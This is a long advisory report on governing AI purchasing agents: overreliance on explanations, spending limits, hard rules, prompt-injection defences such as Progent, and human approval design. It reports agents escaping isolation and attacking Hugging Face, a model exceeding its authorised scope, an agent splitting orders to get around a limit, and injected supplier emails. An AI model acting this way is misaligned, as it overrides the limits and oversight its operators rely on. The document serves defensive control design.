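None of these field experiments compared showing an explanation with hiding it for the same recommendation. Laboratory researchers have often made this comparison, usually with volunteers on short tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging the tone of product reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and the combined accuracy of person and AI did not improve. The table of 200 recommendations shows the same pattern.

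*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled about a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was the stronger of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Both studies are based on older AI systems, so their averages are weak evidence of how a current model and an experienced planner would do together. But they give a company reason to record how the software and the planners perform separately.

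Explanations written by language models have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had people answer questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent paragraph about falling demand gives a planner neither clue, which is another reason to print the logged figures above it.

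Two approaches have reduced overreliance in the laboratory. One makes people think before they see or accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested measures such as having people decide first and making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted wrong advice less often than with ordinary explanations, but they disliked the designs that worked best. The other approach makes wrong answers easier to detect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) used mazes of varying difficulty and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

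If a buyer needs four extra minutes per order to write down her own quantity before seeing the system's recommendation, this would add under seven hours of work a month for the 100 large orders. That would cost about 330 euros, whereas a single wrong large order loses 55,500. For the 4,000 small orders, the extra time would add 13,300 euros a month to the 10,000 already spent on reading them. Errors in those orders lose a total of only 24,000 euros a month, so buyers would have to catch 39 of the 40 wrong orders to break even.

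An explanation that makes errors easy to see, such as one that states the machine hours the plan assumes, can save time instead.

### Running a trial

Since results vary so much between companies, the manufacturer should run a trial with its own planners before paying for explanations or relying on them. It could use the 900 medium orders, which take about three minutes each to review.

For each order, the software decides at random whether the planner sees the explanation. Having each planner work under both conditions is better than giving explanations to only some planners, because with six planners one unusually careful person could determine the result. If reading one explanation teaches a planner something she will use on the next order for the same part, the company should randomise by product group instead. A third condition, showing only the logged figures, would show whether the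 language model's sentences add anything.

If about 1 percent of real orders are wrong, a month of medium orders contains only nine wrong ones, too few to measure overreliance, so the company has to plant more. It should introduce a realistic fault, such as recording boxes as single units or leaving a lost shipment on the books, and let the system produce both the order and the explanation. If someone instead types in a wrong quantity and keeps the old explanation, the two will contradict each other, and planners will find the error more easily than they would in real life. A few planted cases should have false explanations, like the bracket note that wrongly gave demand as the cause.

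The planted orders must go to a copy of the ordering system that can't reach suppliers. Planners should know that the trial includes test cases, but not which ones they are. Knowing this and seeing so many errors will make them more careful than usual, so their overreliance in ordinary work is probably higher than the trial shows.

Forty wrong orders in each group are too few for a reliable comparison. If overreliance were 60 percent without explanations and 80 percent with them, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0 to 40 points. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real 20-point difference, the company needs about 80 wrong orders in each group. Detecting a fall in underreliance from 10 to 5 percent takes about 430 right orders in each group. A month of medium orders plus 160 planted ones is therefore roughly enough, and reviewing them takes 53 hours, or 2,650 euros.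 These calculations assume that each decision is independent. The planted faults need to vary, because a planner who spots a fault once will spot it every time.

The company should write down before the trial which error costs more and what result would make it change the explanations. Afterwards it might report:

Planners accepted 66 of 80 wrong orders with explanations and 49 of 80 without. They overrode 21 of 441 right orders with explanations and 44 of 450 without. Median review time rose from 2.6 to 3.1 minutes.

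Anyone who knows what the two errors cost can use this to work out whether the explanations are worth keeping, which they could not do with a 93 percent acceptance rate.

### Scoring overrides against outcomes

A trial covers only one month and the faults its designers thought to plant. To learn whether planners' judgment helps over a whole year, the manufacturer needs to log every recommendation, what the planner did and why, and what happened later. The log has to include accepted recommendations, because otherwise it would miss the cases where a planner accepted a bad one.

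Suppose the system recommends 500 units of a part, and the planner orders 300 because she expects a customer to leave. Each unit short costs 4 euros in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 1 euro to store.

| Actual demand | Cost of ordering 500 | Cost of ordering 300 | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | €220 | €20 | Saves €200 |
| 420 | €80 | €480 | Loses €400 |

One result is weak evidence, since a sensible override can turn out badly. But after a few hundred entries, the company can total the effects by planner, reason and type of product. The field studies suggest separating new products from old ones, high-earning products from low-earning ones, and increases from cuts. The company should total the effects in money rather than forecast errors, because Kesavan and colleagues found that better forecasts do not necessarily bring more profit. An error of 100 units matters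 more on a part that earns 40 euros than on one that earns 40 cents.

The second row of the log can be misleading. If the planner orders 300 units and customers want 420, the sales record shows 300 sold because no more were in stock, so her override looks perfect. The company has to record unmet requests as well, or it will reward planners for running out of stock.

Even good records can't show everything that would have happened under the other choice. The car-parts trial dealt with this by ignoring overrides in a random selection of stores. The manufacturer could do the same with cheap, reversible orders, using the system's quantity instead of the planner's in a random 10% of overrides. It shouldn't do this when a planner has reported a safety problem or a promise to a customer.

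### Whether explanation should be a precondition

If people often use explanations badly, a company may wonder whether it needs them at all, as long as the system's results are good. Two papers from 2019 give opposing answers.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin argues against using an opaque model and explaining it with a second, simpler one. She prefers interpretable models, whose working a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She objects that the explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, the model would be unnecessary. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. She argues that simple models often do about as well on structured data with meaningful variables, and that people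 can find the faults in these models.

The philosopher Alex John London responds with examples from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also used harmful treatments because plausible theories suggested they would work. London concludes that careful evidence of a system's accuracy for a defined use can justify relying on it even if nobody can explain it, and that insisting on explanation could deny patients the more accurate tool.

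Rudin's argument suits planning data fairly well, since sales, stock and delivery times are structured and have clear meanings. But refusing opaque models can worsen results. In simulations by Baek and colleagues, the ordering formula did better with a language model's forecast when demand was rising. The employees at Tapestry also showed that people don't necessarily correct an interpretable model well. Rudin's argument is stronger for the analyst who maintains the model and has time to test a suspicion before acting on it than for an employee with hundreds of quantities to approve.

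London's argument depends on having the right kind of evidence, and planning often doesn't supply it. In a drug trial, each patient's recovery is largely independent of the others'. The manufacturer's 4,000 small orders may all rest on one forecast, so a month of orders tests that forecast closer to once than 4,000 times. Conditions also change, and a record from when suppliers delivered on time is poor evidence about a month when shipments go missing, much as a trial in adults is poor evidence about infants. The result of a large supplier commitment may also arrive months after the company has signed several more.

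The manufacturer can judge an opaque forecast for small repeat orders mainly by its accuracy, because many results come back within weeks. Large commitments produce too few comparable results, and those come too late, so the finance chief should insist on a model whose inputs and limits a person can check before signing. An agent could still gather the data and translate questions for the solver, as Microsoft's does, without setting the quantity itself.

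Even for small orders, though, accuracy is not quite enough, because a fault affecting all of them could push losses past the board's limit before the first goods arrive and the results reveal it. The purchasing manager needs something she can check sooner, and a one-line explanation of the daily total would do: "Orders are twelve times yesterday's because the pack size for 600 parts changed from 12 to 1." Even without understanding the forecasting model, she could see from this that somebody has loaded the wrong table.

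## Setting and enforcing limits on what an agent can do

A purchasing manager who reads that a pack size has changed from 12 to 1 knows that something is wrong, but the orders keep going out until something stops them. Limits can stop them before she reads about the change. The manufacturer needs several limits between the agent and the supplier because each catches different faults.

### The path of one order

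When an agent proposes a small order, such as 500 brackets at 4 euros each, it should use its own account, not a buyer's. The log then shows which orders came from the agent, and the company can switch the agent off without locking a buyer out.

The agent's account should have only the access the job needs. The agent has to read stock levels, forecasts and contracts, and write draft orders. It doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details or delete records. According to the founder of PocketOS, nothing restricted what the access key could do there, so one bad decision reached the backups. An agent that works for a buyer also shouldn't be able to do more than the buyer can. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, describes a customer-support agent whose tools have wider permissions than the employee it serves.

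A tool is an action that the agent can request from other software, such as "create a draft order", with fields for the supplier, part and quantity. The company decides which tools the agent gets. If one of them sends email, the agent could write "please ship 5,000 brackets" to a supplier. The supplier might treat that as an order, and the limits in the ordering software would not apply to it.

Once the draft is in the ordering software, a program outside the agent checks that the supplier is on the approved list, the price is within 5 percent of the contract price, and the quantity is no more than the factory uses in three months. These checks don't help if the agent fails to order a 3-euro seal, because there is no draft to check. The company therefore also needs an alarm for parts that will run out soon and have no order. The alarm should not count overdue deliveries as open orders. Otherwise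 a lost shipment will prevent it from going off, just as it led the ordering formula to order nothing.

An agent that proposes an order should not be able to release it. Accountants call this segregation of duties. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consultancy Uniqus, describes it as the rule that no one person should start a transaction, authorise it, record it and hold the assets. An agent that coordinates a whole process can do all four unless the system's design prevents it. For example, accounts staff normally compare a supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record before they pay. If one agent can write both the order and the delivery record, a match between them proves very little.

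Uniqus points out that routine reviews of user accounts do not by themselves show what an agent can do through its tools. For example, a purchasing agent may have no right to make payments, but it could have a tool that sends requests to a second agent that has that right.

A separate release program sends the order to the supplier. It can hold the day's small orders until 4 p.m. and check their total before sending any of them. This delays the orders by a few hours, which hardly matters for brackets that take three weeks to arrive.

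The company may still be able to cancel an order after it is released. If the supplier accepts cancellations for five days, the software should store that deadline with the order. The company can then limit the total value of orders it can no longer cancel, which measures its exposure better than the total value of all orders placed. It should also limit cancellations, since an agent that cancelled 4,000 good orders could stop every production line.

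The last limit is a stop switch. It should shut off the release program, which leaves drafts where they are, instead of instructing the agent to stop. This also stops urgent orders, such as the one for the seal, so buyers need a way to place those by hand. The June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, includes switches that shut everything down and others that hand work back to people in stages.

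### When every order is under its limit

Suppose the agent may place orders of up to 5,000 euros without approval, and each of the 4,000 small orders is worth 2,000 euros. Someone then loads a table with the wrong units, so the system doubles every quantity. Each order is now worth 4,000 euros, which is still under the limit, but the month's small orders come to 16 million euros instead of 8 million. If the company loses 30 percent on the excess, the fault costs it 2.4 million euros, which is above the board's limit of 1 million.

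Lowering the order limit to 3,000 euros would catch the doubling but not a fault that added 40 percent to every order. Such a fault would raise each order to 2,800 euros and add 3.2 million euros over the month.

A limit on the daily total works better. Small orders normally total 400,000 euros a day. If the daily total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40,000 euros, a limit of 500,000 euros would stop good orders only once or twice a year. When the quantities double, the release program reaches the limit after 125 of the day's 200 orders, by which point it has released 250,000 euros of excess orders.

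A weekly limit can be tighter than five daily limits combined, which add up to 2.5 million euros. High and low days partly cancel out, so normal spending would go above 2.22 million euros in a week only about once in three years. The table shows how much extra spending gets through in a month if someone finds and fixes the fault as soon as a limit stops the orders.

| Fault in all small orders | €5,000 per order only | With €500,000 a day added | With €2.22 million a week added |
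|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities double | €8.0 million | €0.25 million | €0.25 million |
| Quantities rise by 20% | €1.6 million | €1.6 million | €0.37 million |
| Quantities rise by 5% | €0.4 million | €0.4 million | €0.4 million |

Checking the whole day's orders before the 4 p.m. release would reduce the 0.25 million in the top row to zero. No spending limit catches the 5 percent error in the bottom row, because it looks like an ordinary busy month. To find it, the company has to compare what it bought with what the factory used.

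The total has to cover every agent that can place orders. If the manufacturer runs ten purchasing agents and gives each its own limit of 500,000 euros a day, together they can spend 5 million euros a day.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because no automatic limit stopped its software. This account follows the 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

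Knight was updating the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On the eighth server, the update set off an old function that kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares.

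The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each order would have been useless. A limit on the firm's total position could have worked. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

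Knight relied on people to notice the error. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning it before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too and increased the losses. With a stop switch, they would not have had to diagnose the fault while it was costing about 10 million dollars a minute.

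The purchasing manager could easily make Knight's mistake with a spending limit, even though Knight's software contained no language model and a manufacturer that buys brackets has hours to react rather than minutes. If the limit of 500,000 euros a day only turns a number red on her screen, it will not stop any orders while she is on holiday.

### Instructions, model-based checks and hard limits

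A company can try to enforce the daily limit by writing it into the agent's instructions, having another model judge each order, or putting a fixed rule in the release program. Vendors may call any of these a guardrail.

| Method | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, though it makes a breach less likely | The agent forgets, misreads or overrides it |
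| Model-based check | An error rate, for cases like those in the test | The model misjudges an order, or conditions change |
| Hard limit | That no order breaking the rule gets through this program | The rule or its data is wrong, or the order takes another route |

Here is the daily limit as a hard limit, in plain words that a programmer could turn into code:

```
RULE daily total for small orders

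WHEN   the release program is about to send a small order
ADD    the supplier's price × the quantity
       to the value of all small orders sent today
IF     the total is above €500,000, or any figure is missing
THEN   hold this order and all later ones,
       and alert the purchasing manager
ELSE   send the order
```

The rule has to cover missing figures, because an order with a blank price might otherwise count as zero euros. The program has to handle orders one at a time, because two orders checked at the same moment could each fit under the limit but exceed it together. The agent's account must not be able to change the 500,000-euro limit. Uniqus warns that thresholds in agent systems can change without the formal release that companies require for other software, so a person who wants to raise the limit should also need someone else's approval.

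An agent may also get around a limit without harmful intent, just by trying to finish its task. If the program rejects an order for 6,000 euros with the message "over 5,000", the agent could split it into two orders of 3,000. A weekly limit for each part would catch the split order.

The company has to use a model or a person for judgments that nobody can write as a rule. A rule can check whether a supplier is on the approved list, but not whether the supplier's email suggests it is about to go bankrupt.

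### What tests of fixed rules have found

Researchers have built systems that put such rules between an agent and its tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software pauses and asks the user to confirm.

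They report that their rules stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by an agent that writes and runs code. In tests with a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed also fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent, a drop of about one in 13. The rules for code also raised false alarms. The researchers checked the 333 flagged programs by hand and judged 58 harmless.

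Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for each action by the coding agent. At that rate, checking the manufacturer's 5,000 monthly orders would take roughly 15 seconds in total. The delay is noticeable only when a rule sends the decision to a person.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. About 96 percent of the robot tasks that these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 percent of the hazardous tasks. When given the vague requirement not to pour liquids in a way that causes harm, the model wrote a rule against all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. A request to "prevent excessive orders" could similarly produce a rule that blocks good orders. If a model writes the manufacturer's rules, a buyer should test them on last year's good orders before they take effect.

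*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is designed to protect agents from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line telling the agent to send future orders to a different company. Progent lists the tools the agent may use and the values it may enter, and blocks everything else. In a test set of office, banking and travel tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second test set, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

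On the second test set, Shi and colleagues also tested defences that only changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request or telling the model to disregard other commands, and found them ineffective. On the first set, three model-based detectors missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. The tests mostly used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones can be more resistant. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 percent of the attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5 percent with Progent.

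A fixed list of permissions is awkward when an agent learns what it needs only as it works. Progent therefore lets a language model propose changes to the list. A separate program then works out whether the new list, *P*′, allows anything that the old one, *P*, did not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions that *P* allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, when the agent can do no more than before. Any other change needs approval. The purchasing agent could thus restrict itself to one supplier for the current task but could not add a supplier on its own. In the first test set, only 6 percent of changes needed approval. The figures of 1.0 and 3.9 percent come from runs in which the software approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. With a person reviewing the changes, no attack in the first set succeeded.

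*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. It also notes that Progent checks only the agent's use of tools. If an attacker's email led the agent to write a misleading note to a buyer, Progent would not block the note, and the buyer might then place the bad order herself.

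Cloud companies now sell similar controls. Sure lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which includes identities, policy controls and a gateway for agents' tools, along with comparable products from Microsoft, Google and IBM. Sure relies on the vendors' own descriptions and doesn't test the products. A buyer should ask for the measurements that the researchers published: how many violations the product stopped, how much legitimate work it blocked and how much delay it added. These should come from tests on purchasing, because a product that stops dangerous code may not catch errors in pack sizes.

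### How often a model-based check is wrong

Suppose the manufacturer has a language model check all 5,000 orders, of which 50 are wrong. The model catches 90 percent of the wrong orders but also flags 3 percent of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good orders | 149 | 4,801 | 4,950 |
| Total | 194 | 4,806 | 5,000 |

Only 45 of the 194 flagged orders are really wrong, or 23 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong orders that the check catches and *f* the share of good orders that it flags, then

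share of flagged orders that are wrong = *pd* ÷ [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

With *p* = 0.01, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.03, this is 0.009 ÷ 0.0387, or 23 percent.

The check is still worth having. Reading 194 orders at three minutes each takes under ten hours, while reading every order would take 250. A wrong order costs the company 2,400 euros on average, so if the readers correct all 45, the company saves 108,000 euros a month for about 485 euros of their time.

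Letting the model reject orders outright would be much less attractive. If each good order it rejected cost 400 euros in express shipping, 149 false alarms would cost 59,600 euros. A model-based check is therefore better used to choose which orders a person should read than to block orders.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as the planning system improves. If only 5 orders in 5,000 were wrong, the same check would catch four or five of them and still raise about 150 false alarms. A reader would have to check about 34 flagged orders for each real error, and might well stop reading carefully.

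These figures apply to independent errors. The model catches 90 percent of ordinary mistakes, but if a wrong table doubles all 4,000 small orders, it could miss every one, as could a person who reads orders one at a time.

### Why a second check may add little

If one check misses 10 percent of wrong orders, it seems that two should miss 10 percent of 10 percent, which is 1 percent. That is true only if the second check is as good at catching the orders that the first one missed as it is at catching the rest. In general,

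share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose both checks read the same stock records, and those records are wrong for four of the five orders the first check missed. The second check then misses the same four, so the share that both miss is 10 percent × 80 percent, or 8 percent.

| | Wrong orders missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5 | 149 |
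| Two independent checks | 0.5 on average | 293 |
| Two checks using the same wrong records | 4 | Up to 293 |

The second check has nearly doubled the false alarms, if the two make theirs on different orders, and has caught one more error.

Two checks can share a fault even when they use different data. If both run on the same language model, they may misread an ambiguous email in the same way. Calling one copy the "buyer" and the other the "auditor" doesn't change what the model learned in training. Models from different vendors may also make similar mistakes, so a company should test both checks on the same set of known errors and count how many they both miss.

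Hard limits can depend on shared data as well. Suppose the system needs 100 seals at 20 euros each, but the supplier now sells them in packs of two. The system orders 100 packs and records 2,000 euros, using its old price of 20 euros, but the supplier will charge 4,000. If the same error affects every small order, the company spends 800,000 euros a day while its records show 400,000, and the daily limit never takes effect. The rule above therefore uses the supplier's price, which the program should take from the supplier's confirmation or price list. A person counting boxes at the warehouse would also find the error, but only after the goods arrived.

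### Agents that went beyond their scope

Developers of the most capable models can't yet rely on them to stay within their instructions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests are OpenAI's own and the news came through the press, so outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its scope or how serious the breaches were. A manufacturer has far less influence over a model than its developer does, so it has even less reason to rely on an instruction in the prompt to limit what an agent does.

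In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

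OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, which a purchasing agent has no reason to use, so the manufacturer can learn more from the failed isolation than from the attack itself. OpenAI believed its agents were contained, and it took a week to connect the damage to them. The manufacturer should therefore keep its rules, access keys and logs where no agent's account can change them, and have someone test whether an agent can reach a supplier without going through the release program. Each agent needs its own identity, partly so that the company can trace a strange order the same day a supplier calls about it.

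### Whether to treat an agent like an employee

The accounting profession tends to apply to agents the controls it already uses for people. ACCA's recommendations do this, and INTHEBLACK suggests that a company can review an agent's output much as it would an employee's. The FSB's June draft went further, describing financial institutions adapting their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

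The FSB dropped that idea from its final guidance on 15 October. According to CNA, the FSB now tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it receives new tools or prompts.

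The disagreement has little effect on permissions. The FSB's draft also proposed giving agents identifiers, limiting them to the access they need and requiring approval for risky actions. The way agents reason doesn't make these controls less useful, and a spending limit, for example, works the same way for a program as for a clerk.

The comparison with staff is more misleading when a company estimates what could go wrong. A clerk who confuses boxes with single units might place 40 bad orders in a morning and would probably question the unusual quantities, but an agent can place thousands and may never question them. Two years of good work is also stronger evidence about a clerk than about an agent, because the vendor may replace the agent's model at any time. After such a change, the purchasing manager should reduce the agent's authority until it passes its tests again.

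Segregation of duties also works for people partly because two clerks have different experience and each risks being blamed for the other's fraud. Neither protection applies to two agents running on the same model. If one proposes orders and the other approves them, the manufacturer should treat them as a single employee doing both jobs.

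## Arranging human approval that catches errors

If two agents running on the same model count as one employee, a person has to make the second check on an important order. That check is a control only if the person would stop a bad order. When a buyer approves 50 orders in ten minutes, the manufacturer has very little protection, even though each approval is recorded.

### What an approver needs

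Suppose the agent proposes buying 15,000 euros' worth of pumps, with a note that stock will run out in nine days. An approver who reads only the note is judging how well the agent writes. To check the proposal, she needs the stock count, the open deliveries and the supplier's price, taken directly from the systems that hold them.

Anthropic follows a similar principle in the automatic checker for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's prose, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. Human reviewers can be persuaded too, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to use harmless-looking summaries to get past them.

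Even an accurate order form may leave out information the buyer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. An order for pumps may look reasonable until the buyer learns that it is the third in a week. Approval requests also tend to show a command without its effect, a problem that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found in 31 of 290 reports. The buyer's screen should therefore list recent orders for the same part and state what approval would do, such as "commits €15,000, free to cancel until Friday".

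Her approval should cover exactly what she saw. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent can't change a payment afterwards. The manufacturer's release program can likewise hold any order that differs from the version she approved.

The approver also has to know the work. A purchasing manager may be tempted to have the newest buyer approve orders because the task is dull. In field research on accounting software described by Stanford's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output, even when it was marked as uncertain.

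Experienced buyers can also lose their skill. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. The paper recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A buyer could, for example, work out ten orders a month by hand.

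The buyer must be able to refuse an order without being penalized. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, says that nobody will push the red button if there is a penalty for pushing it. The penalty may be indirect. If the manufacturer ranks buyers by orders processed per hour, each careful check lowers the buyer's rank. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, which rules out the production planner who asked for the pumps.

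Refusing should take no more effort than approving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. If a buyer can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, some bad orders will go through because of the form. A refusal also has to stay in effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies a request. Once the buyer has refused the pumps, the software should hold any other order for the same need until she has seen it.

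### How many orders a person can check

Reading an order takes three minutes, but comparing it with stock, deliveries and prices takes perhaps six. The manufacturer's 5,000 orders a month come to 250 a day, so checking them all would take 25 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than three full-time employees. Checking only the 1,000 medium and large orders takes five hours a day and covers 80 percent of the value.

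Adding orders to the queue can make the reviewer worse at checking all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer, though its results come from modelling, not from observing people. Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of wrong orders when they see 50 orders a day, and 20 percent when they see 250. A reviewer with enough experience costs 60 euros an hour, or 6 euros an order.

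| | Medium and large orders | Every order |
|---|---|---|
| Orders reviewed a month | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss from wrong orders among them | €96,000 | €120,000 |
| Share caught | 70% | 20% |
| Loss prevented | €67,200 | €24,000 |
| Cost of review | €6,000 | €30,000 |

Reviewing every order instead of only the larger ones means reviewing five times as many, but it prevents about a third as much loss and costs more than it saves. Even if the reviewers never tired and kept catching 70 percent of errors, reviewing every order would leave the manufacturer 7,200 euros a month worse off.

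Human oversight can easily become the most expensive part of an automated process. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by Wei You Pan of the software vendor MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the agent's variable running costs, and use of the language model made up 20 to 25 percent.

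### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an order is worthwhile when

error rate × share of value lost × catch rate × order value > cost of the review.

If 1 percent of orders are wrong, a wrong order loses 30 percent of its value and the reviewer catches 70 percent of wrong orders, a review saves on average 0.0021 times the order value. A 6-euro review therefore saves more than it costs only if the order is worth more than 6 ÷ 0.0021, or about 2,900 euros. If the reviewer catches only 20 percent of wrong orders, the threshold rises to 10,000 euros.

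Reviewing the average small order, worth 2,000 euros, would save 4.20 euros and cost 6 euros. But the order value above which a review saves more than it costs depends on the supplier. If 5 percent of orders to a new supplier are wrong, that value is about 570 euros, so the manufacturer should review most small orders to that supplier until the supplier has a track record.

Reviewers also refuse some good orders. If they wrongly refuse one in a hundred, and each refusal costs 400 euros in express shipping, this adds about 4 euros to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from 2,900 to 4,700 euros. An error in an order for a cheap part can lose far more than the order is worth if it stops a production line, so the manufacturer should list such parts and check every order for them, whatever its value.

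### Errors that no single order shows

The calculation treats each review as protecting one order, so it works only for independent errors. When a forecast runs slightly high, no single order looks wrong, so the buyer's catch rate for that fault is close to zero. But if she did recognise it, she could save money on every order that used the forecast.

To have a chance of recognising it, she needs to see some totals before she opens the first order.

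| What the approver compares | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Today's total and number of orders with the same weekday in recent weeks | Wrong units, or a plan that ran twice |
| Each part's quantity with its last few orders, listing those that more than doubled | A wrong pack size |
| Yesterday's pack sizes, prices, delivery times and limits with today's | The change behind a jump in orders |
| Stock plus deliveries with expected use, leaving out overdue deliveries | Lost shipments, or a part nobody has ordered |
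| Last month's forecast with actual use, part by part | A forecast that runs high or low |

Counting the parts for which the forecast was too high can reveal even a small bias. Suppose the use of a typical part varies around an unbiased forecast with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Out of 600 parts, an unbiased forecast will be too high for about 300, while a forecast that runs 5 percent high will be too high for about 360. If the parts vary independently, chance would rarely move the count by more than 25. But a slow month can reduce the use of every part together, so a lopsided count is a reason to investigate the forecast, not proof that it is biased.

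The approver also needs a button that holds all of the day's orders at once. If she can only refuse them one at a time, she may still be refusing orders hours after she finds the fault.

### How people approve in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that people miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

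At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the review threshold would be about 14,700 euros, just below the average medium order. At 5 percent it would be 40,000 euros.

Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those, so having a person review what the checker allowed would have helped very little. Anthropic published these results while making the checker the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the checker missed 17 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

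Oversight also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt to correct an error. In 17 percent of interruptions, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

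The manufacturer should be especially careful about raising the agent's limits on the basis of past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

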